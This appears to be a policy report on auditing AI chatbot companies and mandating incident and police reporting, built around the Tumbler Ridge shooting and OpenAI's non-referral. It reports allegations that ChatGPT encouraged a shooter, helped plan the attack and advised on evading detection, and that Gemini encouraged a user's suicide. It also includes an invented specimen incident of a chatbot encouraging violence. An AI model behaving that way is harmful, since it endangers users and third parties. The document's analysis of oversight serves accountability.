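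| Concern for the company's image decided the matter | Victims' lawsuits | Alleged, and OpenAI disputes it |
| OpenAI's newer rules would have led to a referral | OpenAI | Asserted |

In an apology quoted by DW, Altman said he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". He confirmed that OpenAI made no referral, but he did not concede that reviewers misapplied the rules they had.

The Government of British Columbia (2026) describes the messages as "explicit, flagged threats", while OpenAI says it found no credible and imminent planning in them. Both descriptions could be fair, since a person can make an explicit threat without naming a date or a target.

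Weichel reports that British Columbia asked OpenAI for the chat history and OpenAI refused. The victims' lawyers had obtained at least some of it and quoted passages, which OpenAI tried to keep sealed. On December 3, a federal judge in California ordered the passages released, except for some material about weapons and explosives. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had cited privacy law and the police investigation, but that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy.

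NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' allegations that ChatGPT encouraged the shooter, helped her plan and advised her on avoiding detection. OpenAI replied that the plaintiffs had quoted the chats selectively. According to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese news report on the filing, OpenAI said ChatGPT had refused her requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. As in the Gavalas case, both accounts could be true, and anyone with the full logs could classify the replies.

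OpenAI's figure of 1,800 refusals is a partial defence of the chatbot, but it raises a question about the monitoring, since one would expect a system that looks for dangerous users to detect a user whose requests the model keeps refusing. If most of the refusals came before the June ban, the system did detect the user. If many came on the second account, an auditor would want to know whether refusals count towards a flag at all.

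### The threshold then and now

OpenAI's descriptions of its old threshold for involving the police don't quite match. In February 2026 the company said it involved them only when there was a credible and imminent *risk* of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary's letter refers to credible and imminent *planning*, which is narrower, because somebody can be dangerous without describing a plan. The difference may be due to loose drafting. An auditor could check by reading the instructions that reviewers had in June 2025.

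O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since adopted more flexible criteria, which allow for users who never spell out a plan. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. She wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would report the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today.

The letter dates these changes only to "several months ago". Global News asked OpenAI when they took effect but got no answer. The date matters because, according to OpenAI, Van Rootselaar was still using ChatGPT in the autumn of 2025. If the new criteria were already in force, the main question is why nobody at OpenAI applied them to the second account. If they came later, reviewers would have judged that account by the old criteria, even if they had found it.

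An auditor could test O'Leary's claim by giving trained reviewers the June 2025 file and 200 others that OpenAI had declined to refer, with names removed. The reviewers would apply the current criteria without knowing what any user did afterwards. They might well recognise the June file because the case is so famous, so their decisions on the other files would be at least as informative. If they referred only three of the others along with the June file, the new criteria would seem to pick out something unusual about it. If they referred 150 of the others as well, O'Leary's claim would be true, but only because many more people would be referred to the police under the new threshold.

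OpenAI agreed to do something similar itself. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon asked the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the previous year, and that Altman told him this was already under way. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* also reports that Altman agreed. The number of old cases that crossed the new threshold would show how much the rules had changed. But a company that reviews its own decisions has a reason to find few mistakes, so an auditor should review a sample of the same messages.

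### Records an auditor would need

According to OpenAI's April 2026 statement on violence, serious cases go from a first human review to a deeper investigation that uses "structured criteria". If OpenAI follows this process, each step should leave a record.

| Record | What it could settle about Tumbler Ridge |
|---|---|
| Flags, with times, categories and scores | Whether the second account ever raised one |
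| Reviewers' notes and recommendations | Whether staff recommended a referral, and who decided against it |
| Referrals made and declined | Whether OpenAI treated similar users in the same way |
| Referral criteria, with the dates each version applied | Which threshold covered which conversation |
| Versions of the model, classifiers and system instructions | Whether an update in autumn 2025 changed the replies, as plaintiffs allege |
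| Links between accounts | When OpenAI could have connected the second account to the first |
| Retained logs and deletion records | Which conversations no longer exist |

The reasons behind a decision matter as much as the decision. A note from June 2025 with the words "no target, no date, user seems to be writing fiction" would be evidence of careful judgement, even if the judgement turned out to be terrible, but a note with only "does not meet threshold" would not. An explanation written after the shooting is much less useful than either note.

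Labels can also mislead an auditor who has only part of the file. NPR reports from court documents that OpenAI's system flagged the first account for "gun violence activity and planning". That label could be a finding that the user was planning an attack or, just as easily, the name of a broad category that also covers violent stories. An auditor could tell which from the classifier's definitions and the messages it scored.

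An auditor shouldn't rely only on case files the company has prepared. The usual precaution is to trace records in both directions, checking whether each flag in the raw system data reached a reviewer and whether each reviewer's decision corresponds to a flag. The auditor should also ask about gaps in the case numbers and how long the company keeps chats. If the company deletes ordinary chats sooner than flagged ones, the conversations its monitoring missed will disappear first, so it would have to start preserving a sample of ordinary chats before the audit period begins.

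### What Canadian authorities have obtained

Several public bodies in Canada have sought parts of this evidence. Solomon asked the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government research body, to assess OpenAI's safety protocols. In April he said the institute had gained access to all of them and was writing a report, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). The protocols can show that OpenAI tells reviewers to consider a user's behaviour over time, but checking whether reviewers do so requires case files.

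British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for more information, including about its practices and the "specific interactions" that its products had with the shooter. The company didn't comply. The commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered OpenAI to produce the information, which OpenAI then challenged in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). The investigation covers how the company used personal information, including whether the chatbot's responses could influence behaviour. It may not cover the decision not to call the police.

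The RCMP has probably received the most records from OpenAI. According to a court filing described by CFJC Today, OpenAI voluntarily told the police about the two accounts, and on March 6 a judge ordered it to produce the accounts' ChatGPT records. But the police were investigating the shooting, and an officer wrote that, as far as he knew, OpenAI was not under investigation for the offence. The police therefore have little reason to ask how many similar users the company declined to report.

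Legal powers don't guarantee an independent look at the data. In an earlier privacy investigation of OpenAI, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partner agencies relied heavily on written statements from the company's lawyers and interviews with employees. Some of this evidence was OpenAI's own descriptions of its safeguards and results from its own tests. That may be enough to establish what a policy says, but checking how well monitoring works requires a sample that the company didn't choose.

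### Sampling real conversations

Dangerous conversations are rare, so a random sample of chats will contain few of them. A sample of only flagged chats will contain many, but it will leave out any that the monitoring missed. An auditor can address both problems by sampling many flagged chats and some unflagged ones, then weighting the results to correct for the different sampling rates.

In an example with invented numbers, users have 10 million conversations with a chatbot in a month. The company claims that its monitoring flags at least 80% of conversations in which a user shows real intent to hurt somebody. The auditor can read 10,000 conversations. If about 5,000 of the 10 million show such intent, a simple random sample would contain about five of them, far too few to test the claim.

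The auditor instead divides the conversations into three groups, using the classifier's scores:

| Group | Conversations | Number read | Dangerous ones found | Weight | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 10 | 3,000 |
| Just below the threshold | 190,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 95 | 1,900 |
| All others | 9,800,000 | 7,000 | 0 | 1,400 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 320 | | 4,900 |

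The weight is the number of conversations in the group divided by the number read. Each conversation the auditor reads in the flagged group stands for 10, while each one in the last group stands for 1,400. The estimated number of dangerous conversations is the sum, over the groups, of

*weight × dangerous conversations found*

With the weights, 3,000 of 4,900 dangerous conversations had been flagged, or 61%. The unweighted share, 300 of the 320 that the auditor found, or 94%, is too high because the auditor read one in ten flagged conversations but only one in 95 of the near misses.

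The estimate is also subject to sampling error. Finding 20 dangerous conversations in a sample of 2,000 is consistent with a true total of about 1,200 to 2,900 in the middle group. Even if the total were only 1,200, the monitoring would have caught about 71% of the dangerous conversations in the first two groups, so the claim of 80% is very probably false.

The last group is harder to assess. The auditor found no dangerous conversations in a sample of 7,000, but by the rule of three, the group's 9.8 million conversations could still include up to about 4,200. The share that the monitoring caught could therefore be as low as 33%. This audit can refute a claim of 80%, but it couldn't have confirmed a claim of 50%. To lower the upper limit from 4,200 to 420, the auditor would have to read ten times as many conversations from that group.

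The auditor can search the last group with less work by running a different detection program over it and reading whatever that program flags. The auditor should still read a random sample, because two programs trained on similar examples may miss the same things.

The same sample can test a behaviour claim. Suppose the chatbot gave usable help with violence in 15 of the 300 flagged conversations and in 6 of the 20 near misses. That is 21 out of 320, or about 7%, before weighting, and 720 out of 4,900, or about 15%, after weighting. The rate doubles because the chatbot gave usable help more often in the conversations that the monitoring missed. This is quite plausible in practice, since a disguised request may get past both the chatbot and the classifier.

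A single conversation may be too small a unit to audit. Van Rootselaar used ChatGPT for months, and a plan may become apparent only across several chats. To check claims about referral, an auditor would do better to sample accounts and read the recent history of each one and of any accounts linked to it. Each case would take longer, so the auditor would have to review fewer of them.

An auditor can check some process claims without weighting. To check OpenAI's statement that trained staff assess each flagged conversation, an auditor could draw 300 flagged conversations at random and look for a reviewer's record of each. If all 300 had one, the share of flagged conversations that nobody assessed would probably be below 1%.

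Dangerous users who returned after a ban are the hardest to count, because those OpenAI never recognised look like new users. An auditor could open test accounts, get them banned with the security team's knowledge, and then return in various ways to see which returns the system catches. The result would be a rough guide, since real users may be more careful than the testers or much less careful. NPR reports from court documents that Van Rootselaar made her second account on the same device as the first, so returning on the same device would be a sensible first test.

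### Protecting users' privacy

Outside readers would see some very private conversations, mostly from people who have done nothing wrong. In the invented example, the auditor reads 9,000 conversations that no system had flagged, or fewer than one in 1,000 of the unflagged conversations. The small proportion would probably not do much to reassure the people whose conversations were read.

OpenAI's own reviewers already read flagged chats, and the company says they work in secure systems with limited access and are bound by confidentiality. Auditors could work inside the same systems under the same rules, without copying anything out. Software could replace names, addresses and employers before a person sees the text. It will miss some, especially in long personal stories, so the company should also log which conversations each auditor opens.

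Auditors can also use times, scores, case numbers and reviewers' decisions to check whether each flag reached a human and how long that took, without reading any conversations. They need the text only for questions of judgement, such as whether a declined case should have led to a referral. The published report needs to include only counts and the definitions the auditors used when reading conversations.

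Before auditors start reading conversations, there has to be a rule for what they do if they find a recent one in which someone seems about to hurt people. Ignoring it would be indefensible, but if auditors contacted the police themselves, users would in effect face a second monitoring system. The simplest rule is for the auditor to send the case to the company's referral team at once and record what the team does with it.

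In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, OpenAI argued that the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications, supported keeping the logs sealed. The judge found that the company had failed to show that the act applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press. That order concerned court records, so it doesn't settle whether a company may show chats to an auditor. A company that wanted an audit could reduce the legal doubt by telling users about the audit in its privacy policy beforehand.

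Privacy is also a reason to audit companies before asking them to refer more users to the police. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026), written soon after the shooting, objects to treating more police reports as the answer. An audit can show how a reporting threshold works in practice without giving the police any more users' names. It may even find that a company reports too many people.

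### Embedded assessors and auditing proposals

Two leading companies have recently given outsiders internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, have access much like an employee's. Anthropic compared them to bank examiners who work inside the bank they supervise. The company can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

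OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

These arrangements give assessors much more access than outside testers get, but they would probably not have caught the June 2025 decision. METR is best known for measuring how long a task AI systems can complete by themselves, and Apollo Research for studying deception by models. Transluce builds tools for examining how models behave, and Goodfire studies their internal workings. None of the four specialises in suicide prevention or in the review of flagged accounts. The company also has a say in which questions assessors ask, because it has to agree to the scope. An assessor studying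 whether a model could evade human control may not be able to open the referral files, even if a news story makes them relevant.

A company could fill this gap by adding clinicians and threat-assessment specialists to such a team and having it review flags and referrals as well. Outsiders already have secure access to internal systems, which is the difficult part to arrange.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has proposed a more general system. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues define such auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. The paper sets out four assurance levels, from a time-limited audit to continuous verification designed to hold up even if the company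 tries to deceive the auditor. Its list of risks includes social harms such as the facilitation of self-harm, so the proposal covers harm to chatbot users.

Grading audits by level would help readers, because "independently audited" can otherwise mean anything from a week of interviews to a year inside the company. For Tumbler Ridge, even a short audit could check the wording of the threshold in June 2025. An allegation that leaders overruled the safety team would need a higher-level audit, since those leaders would control the relevant messages.

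*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can only send prompts and read replies will miss too much. It recommends that they also see the model's internal workings and "outside-the-box" information, such as documentation, deployment details and the results of internal tests. Outside-the-box information matters most for checking safety claims against incidents, because a model's internal workings wouldn't show why a reviewer closed a case.

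### Audit duties in platform law

The closest legal model is the European Union's Digital Services Act. It requires the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The company must give auditors access to relevant data and premises. An audit firm can't have sold the company other related services in the previous 12 months, and can't tie its fee to the result. The company may remove confidential information from the report it publishes, but regulators receive the full version.

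The act covers harm to users more directly than the embedded arrangements do. Platforms must assess risks to minors and to people's physical and mental well-being, and auditors check whether they have done so properly. But lawmakers wrote it for social networks, marketplaces and search engines. It applies only after the European Commission designates a service, and if the designation covered only a chatbot's search feature, the audit might leave out private conversations about suicide.

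Britain's Online Safety Act lets the regulator, Ofcom, require a report from a "skilled person", at the company's expense, when it wants to examine a particular problem. This could suit a case like Tumbler Ridge, where the question is specific and urgent. But the act originally targeted search engines and services where users share content with one another, so it fits private chats with a bot poorly.

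Early versions of SB 243, California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, required regular third-party audits, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill. Giansante's *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* criticises a similar gap in Canada, where companies set their own thresholds for telling the police and face no enforceable consequences when they get them wrong.

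### Capture, cost and false reassurance

An auditor who depends on the company for money or access has a reason to be lenient, a problem well documented in other fields. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who regularly reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In the experimental group, auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central pool and had their measurements checked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

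Judging a chatbot conversation leaves more room for honest disagreement than measuring smokestack emissions. If anything, this makes the auditor's incentives more important, because a lenient reading is harder to expose. AI companies could copy most of the Gujarat design by paying into a common fund that assigns the auditors. METR has avoided part of the problem by declining payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it still depends on them for access.

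Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. If two people each spent ten minutes on every one of the 10,000 conversations in the example, the reading would take about 3,300 hours and cost about $330,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. Long conversations would raise the cost, as would building the secure access, but the total would be small for a company with hundreds of millions of users. For a startup with one companion app, it might be a large share of the budget. A regulator could reasonably ask such a startup for a smaller sample and accept a less precise answer.

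People on both sides of the debate worry about false reassurance, and Tumbler Ridge shows why. Suppose an auditor had visited OpenAI in July 2025 to check only the claim that trained staff assess flagged accounts and ban those that break the rules. The Van Rootselaar file would have passed, because the system had flagged the account, people had reviewed it, and OpenAI had banned the user. The company could have truthfully announced that an independent audit had confirmed its process, while she kept using ChatGPT from another account.

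An audit of that claim alone would have been accurate but nearly useless. A better one would also have asked how many banned users come back, what the reviewers had decided not to report, and whether outside experts reading the same files would have decided differently. Choosing the questions therefore affects the result more than editing the report does, and the company currently has a large say in both. Auditors can reduce this problem by listing at the top of the report the exact claim they tested and the claims they asked to test but couldn't.

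## What mandatory incident reporting covers and what it would need

An inside audit happens only if a company agrees to it or a law requires it. Lawmakers have more often chosen the lighter requirement that companies report certain events after they happen. A company may have to tell a safety regulator that its product failed or tell the police that a user seems dangerous, and people tend to confuse these two duties in public debate.

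One conversation could call for reports to both the regulator and the police. If a chatbot urged a man to attack a stranger, the regulator would need the chatbot's replies, the model version and some idea of how often the same thing happens to other users, but not the man's name. The police would need his name and address within hours and would have little use for the model version. A needless report to the police can also do more harm, because it can send officers to the home of someone who was writing a novel, whereas a needless report to the regulator wastes some staff time.

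### What companies have to report now

In May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found laws requiring AI incident reports only in the European Union, California and, from 2027, New York. Illinois has since adopted one, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The table also includes California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, and Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), which Parliament has not passed.

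| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems | Death, serious harm to health and some other serious harms | Usually 15 days, 10 for a death | National authorities | Nothing required |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office, sometimes national authorities | Nothing required |
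| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Catastrophic harm, and certain security breaches and losses of control | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or another authority in urgent cases | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large frontier developers | Much the same as SB 53 | 72 hours | A state office in the Department of Financial Services | No duty to publish the reports |
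| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | None, since it asks for totals | Yearly from July 2027 | Office of Suicide Prevention | Data from the reports |
| Canada's Bill C-34 | Operators of large chatbots | None, since it asks for a regular "digital safety plan" | Left to regulations | Digital Safety Commission | The plan, minus trade secrets and details of police reports |

The European duty in Article 55 has applied since August 2025. The one for high-risk systems was due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of the rules for those systems, in many cases until December 2027.

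### A Gavalas-type death under each law

Suppose a man dies by suicide after weeks of conversation in which a chatbot gave him a hotline number several times and also encouraged him to die, as the Gavalas family alleges Gemini did. Suppose also that each law applies where he lived.

Article 73 probably wouldn't require a report, because general chatbots aren't on the EU's list of high-risk uses, which covers areas such as hiring, credit and policing. Article 55 is more promising because it covers the models behind the biggest chatbots, and the act counts an incident as serious if it leads "directly or indirectly" to a death. A voluntary code of practice gives its signatories, including Google and OpenAI, ten days to report such a death. But the company is the first to judge whether its model led to the death, and OpenAI's court answer to Adam Raine's parents shows how a company may judge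 that. A company that sincerely believed its chatbot had played no part could decide not to file a report.

SB 53 wouldn't cover the death. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The law also covers a loss of control that causes a death, but the drafters were evidently thinking of systems that escape human oversight. It would be a stretch to argue that a model is out of its developer's control because it urges suicide against its training. The RAISE Act probably wouldn't cover the death either.

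SB 243 requires operators to report how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous year, along with their protocols for handling suicidal thoughts. The messages that gave the man a hotline number would add to that total, but the replies that encouraged him wouldn't appear anywhere. The total is also hard to interpret. An operator would report zero if its chatbot never referred anyone and a large number if it referred everyone. The total also wouldn't distinguish a chatbot that gives the hotline number and then encourages suicide from one that gives the number and stops.

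Bill C-34 comes closer to what Google and OpenAI claim about their chatbots. It lists encouraging suicide, self-harm or serious violence as a "harmful behaviour", whether or not anyone is hurt. Operators would have to reduce the risk of such behaviour and assess in their safety plans how well their measures work. But the only failures the chatbot section explicitly requires them to count are those that users flag. A man in Gavalas's alleged state would be unlikely to flag the chatbot he trusted. For social media, the bill also requires operators to report the volume of harmful content on the service, including content that no user flagged, but it has no matching provision for chatbots.

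Even where companies have a duty to report, the reporting period may start late, because European deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of the incident. If Google first learned of Gavalas's death from the lawsuit, a ten-day limit would have started about five months after he died. Outsiders also can't track what happens to the reports. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the two European duties send reports to different parts of the EU system, where nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them.

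In the United States, a federal law could remove some of the state duties. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would override for three years state laws specifically regulating the development of AI models. Nobody has formally introduced it, and any federal bill still pending when the next Congress begins on January 3, 2027, will lapse. If Congress adopted the draft as written, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would be most at risk because they regulate model developers, while SB 243 might survive because it regulates the chatbots people use.

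### How crash reports and drug reports work

Two older reporting systems have dealt with most of the problems that a chatbot regime would face. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The order covers a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company can't avoid reporting it by deciding that its software wasn't at fault.

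Since a 2025 revision, companies have had five days to report serious crashes. They report minor crashes of driverless cars monthly. The form has fields for the software version, the injuries and a description of events, among others. NHTSA publishes the reports as a data file, but companies can ask it to withhold the description and the software version as confidential, and these are two of the most useful fields for checking a safety claim.

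The order collects crash reports but not every company's mileage, so the data file alone can't show whose cars crash more often. Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate the mileage themselves to show that reported crashes per million miles had fallen.

Under-reporting is a smaller problem with cars than with chatbots, since a crash usually leaves damage, witnesses and sensor data. But a report can still omit the most serious part of a crash. In 2024 the robotaxi company Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty because its reports on a San Francisco crash didn't mention that the car had dragged a pedestrian after hitting her.

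Medicines are a closer parallel, because many people who take a drug get ill for unrelated reasons, just as many people who talk to chatbots about suicide were suicidal beforehand. American manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days about any serious reaction that the drug's label doesn't mention, whether or not they believe the drug caused it. A report needs only a patient, a reporter, a suspect drug and an event. Doctors and patients can also report directly. Under the rules, filing a report is not an admission that the drug did harm, which removes one reason not to report.

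Even so, most reactions go unreported. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions never reached the reporting systems. Regulators therefore don't treat the count as a rate. One thing they do is compare proportions. If *a* of a drug's *n* reports mention a certain reaction, and *c* of the *m* reports about all other drugs mention it, the proportional reporting ratio is

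*(a / n) ÷ (c / m)*

The same calculation would work for chatbots. Suppose 40 of the 200 reports about one chatbot say that it encouraged self-harm, compared with 50 of the 1,000 reports about all other chatbots. The ratio is 20% divided by 5%, or 4. If people who use the first chatbot are half as likely to report any problem, both the 40 and the 200 fall by half and the ratio stays the same, so the method doesn't require knowing what fraction of incidents people report. It fails if something changes the reporting of one problem with one product, as a famous lawsuit over self-harm would.

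A high ratio is therefore a reason to investigate but proves little by itself. In 1999, American health officials suspended the use of a new rotavirus vaccine after 15 reports of bowel obstruction in babies. Researchers then confirmed the link by comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated babies. A chatbot regulator would need the power to order an equivalent study, using a random sample of conversations from the company's records.

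### Designing a duty for chatbots

A trigger for chatbot reports could be modeled on the 30-second rule. A company would report any death or serious injury from suicide, self-harm or violence if the person who caused it had discussed that harm with the chatbot in, say, the previous 30 days. Many of the reports would describe conversations in which the chatbot responded well. A regulator would need those too, to tell whether bad replies are more common before a death than in other conversations about suicide.

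Injury can't be the only trigger for a report, because the same reply may lead to a death in one case and to nothing in another. The company should also report near misses, replies that encourage suicide or violence, and replies that give usable help to somebody who has stated an intention to cause harm.

If developers had to file a separate report for every bad reply, the regulator would get more reports than it could handle. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots failed in about four million American conversations about self-harm in 2025. That may be far too high, but even a tenth of it would mean more than 1,000 reports a day. The regulator could instead separate serious incidents from minor ones, as NHTSA does with crashes. Developers would report injuries, near misses and the worst replies individually, and include everything else in monthly totals.

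Chatbot companies often won't know that a user has died, so families, doctors and coroners need a way to report directly. The company would then have a fixed time to add its records. Bill C-34 would partly meet this need by letting anyone in Canada make a submission to the Commission about a chatbot's harmful behaviour. Employees who made submissions could ask the Commission to keep their names confidential.

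From the day a company learns of an incident, it would have to preserve the full log, the system instructions, the flags and reviewers' notes, and a record of which model answered each message. C-34 would make social media companies keep violent content for a year after taking it down. Its chatbot section has no such rule, only a general duty to keep whatever records are needed to check compliance.

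The hardest problem is that a company that has to report only the failures it discovers has an incentive to look for them less. The bill states that it does not require companies to search proactively for harmful content, which protects privacy but leaves this incentive in place. A duty to publish exposure figures, with a failure rate from a random sample, would weaken the incentive, because a company would have to read the sample whether or not anybody had complained. A few thousand conversations a month, read under the same privacy rules as an audit, would be enough for the largest companies, and smaller ones could take a sample once a year.

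First reports will contain mistakes and gaps, so the regime should accept "unknown" as an answer in them and set a date for a second report. The European code similarly provides for updates until the company resolves the incident and a final report afterwards. The regulator, not the company, should write the public summary and break down the totals by product and model version.

Companies would object that plaintiffs' lawyers will use every report. The lawyers probably will, and some companies will write evasive reports as a result. A rule like the FDA's, under which a report is not an admission, would help a little. Fixed fields would help more, because it is harder to be evasive when entering the number of replies that encouraged violence than when writing free text.

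### A specimen report

The chatbot, the company's figures and the incident below are all invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Report | Second report, May 14, 2027 (the first was on April 20) |
| Type of event | Near miss, violence towards another person |
| What happened | The user went to a former manager's home intending to hurt him. The user's sister followed and took him home. |
| How the company learned | A complaint from the sister, April 16 |
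| Conversation | March 2 to April 11, 2027, 3,140 messages |
| Product and model | Larkspur app, model 4.1 until March 29 and 4.2 afterwards |
| Account | Adult by stated age, memory on, role-play character in use |
| Replies, coded by two people | 9 encouraged violence, 2 assisted, 31 discouraged. The coders disagreed about 6 others. |
| Safeguards | The classifier flagged 4 messages, and nobody reviewed them. A crisis message appeared 3 times. No ban, no referral. |
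| Records preserved | Full log, flags and system instructions. The user had deleted one chat, which the company could not recover. |
| Exposure | About 41,000 conversations in April in which a user stated an intention to hurt someone |
| Similar failures | 6 in a random sample of 5,000 of those conversations |
| Suspected cause | 8 of the 9 encouraging replies came after the change to model 4.2 |
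| Changes made | Staff have reviewed all flags within a day since May 3. The company has not changed the model. |
| Still unknown | Whether the user had a second account |
| Next report due | August 14, 2027 |

The row of coded replies is enough to check a claim that Larkspur never encourages violence. The row about safeguards contradicts a claim that staff review every flagged conversation. A claim that failures are rare can be tested with the sample. Six failures in 5,000 of these conversations is a rate of 0.12%, which suggests about 49 failures in April. Because six is a small number, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 107.

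The entry about model 4.2 is a good lead, but the conversation had also grown much longer by the end of March. Replaying the conversation on both versions would help distinguish between the two explanations. The public report would leave out the visit to the manager's home and the exact dates, because the people involved might recognise them, and would keep almost everything else.

### Reporting dangerous users to the police

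Canadians began debating the second duty in February 2026, when they learned that OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account months earlier without telling the police. OpenAI had broken no law. Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap* explains that Canadian and American law both allow a company to pass on a user's information in an emergency but don't require it. The US Stored Communications Act, which may not cover ChatGPT, lets a provider disclose messages when it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires doing so.

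The case for a legal threshold draws on the rules for other professions. Giansante notes that banks must flag transactions linked to money laundering and that health professionals have duties when a patient poses a serious threat. Neither group sets its own threshold, and she argues that companies that set their own will tend not to act. Under a uniform threshold, the same message would also have the same consequences on ChatGPT as on Gemini, and auditors could check a company's decisions against that threshold rather than the company's own policy.

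Van Dort proposes a reporting model based on American child-protection law. Under that law, companies that learn of child sexual abuse material must report it to a national tipline or face fines of up to $850,000, but they don't have to search for it. The tipline forwards the reports to the police. For threats of violence, Van Dort would add a panel of experts between the tipline and the police.

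The main objection to requiring companies to report violent threats is that a chat alone gives them too little information to judge whether someone is dangerous. Diab, in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, argues that threat assessment depends on a person's history, capability and access to weapons as well as their words, and that even health professionals find it difficult. People also write violent things to chatbots for many harmless reasons, such as drafting a crime novel, playing a game or venting anger that passes. A bank that reports a suspicious transfer, by contrast, doesn't have to predict what a person will do next.

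Diab's own account of Tumbler Ridge weakens this argument, though. The police already knew about the shooter's mental health crises and had once seized firearms from her home. OpenAI lacked this context, and the police hadn't seen her chats. Missing context is a strong reason not to let the company make the final decision, but a much weaker reason not to pass the information to somebody who could put the two together. A referral still might not have prevented the shooting, since the police might have treated it as one more report about a person they already knew.

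Diab also expects a very large number of referrals, because a company that can be penalized for not reporting will report anything doubtful. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 million Canadians use a chatbot and 20 of them are planning serious violence. A detector that finds 16 of the 20 and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others would flag about 1,000 harmless people, or more than 60 for each dangerous person it finds. If human reviewers dismissed 95% of the false alarms, the police would receive reports on about 50 harmless people and perhaps 14 dangerous ones, which seems manageable. If the threat of a fine made reviewers so cautious that they dismissed only half, the police would receive reports on about 500 harmless people and at most 16 dangerous ones.

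The number of reports therefore depends mostly on how the law treats doubtful cases. For comparison, OpenAI reported a little over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 under its own voluntary rules. A triage body would reduce the burden on the police, and Diab accepts that it could reduce over-reporting. He objects that it would still depend on companies scanning millions of private conversations, which is true, but OpenAI already scans them. The law could make this worse if it penalised companies for failing to detect a threat, and would change it less if it penalised them only for failing to report one they had already found.

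The privacy objection overlaps with a worry about people in distress. Diab expects that users who think anything they type could reach the police will hold back or stop talking. Some of them will have violent thoughts they would never act on, and might have accepted advice to see a professional. This effect is hard to measure because conversations that never happen leave no logs. A law could limit it by not requiring reports about suicidal users and by stating the threshold for reporting in language ordinary users can understand.

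Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, take a middle position. They oppose prioritising police reports, because these are made only when harm is already close and do nothing about how the chatbot was built. They think OpenAI's fear of sending police to a young person's door is "not entirely unreasonable", but they argue that a company shouldn't settle that trade-off alone, and they want a regulator to set and oversee the thresholds. This seems the most defensible of the three positions, though a regulator would still have to choose a threshold, and all of Diab's objections would apply to that choice.

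### What Bill C-34 would do about referrals

Bill C-34, which the Canadian government introduced on June 10, 2026, largely avoids a reporting duty. The Digital Safety Commission would have to issue guidelines on when a company "should" notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and what information to send. The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general had asked for a requirement, but the federal culture minister, Marc Miller, told her the government preferred guidelines.

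The threshold in the bill is low. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone killing or seriously injuring another person. OpenAI's threshold in June 2025 required credible and imminent planning. The bill's wording does not require a plan or imminent harm, so a company that followed it closely would probably refer many more people. The guidelines would not cover users who are a danger only to themselves.

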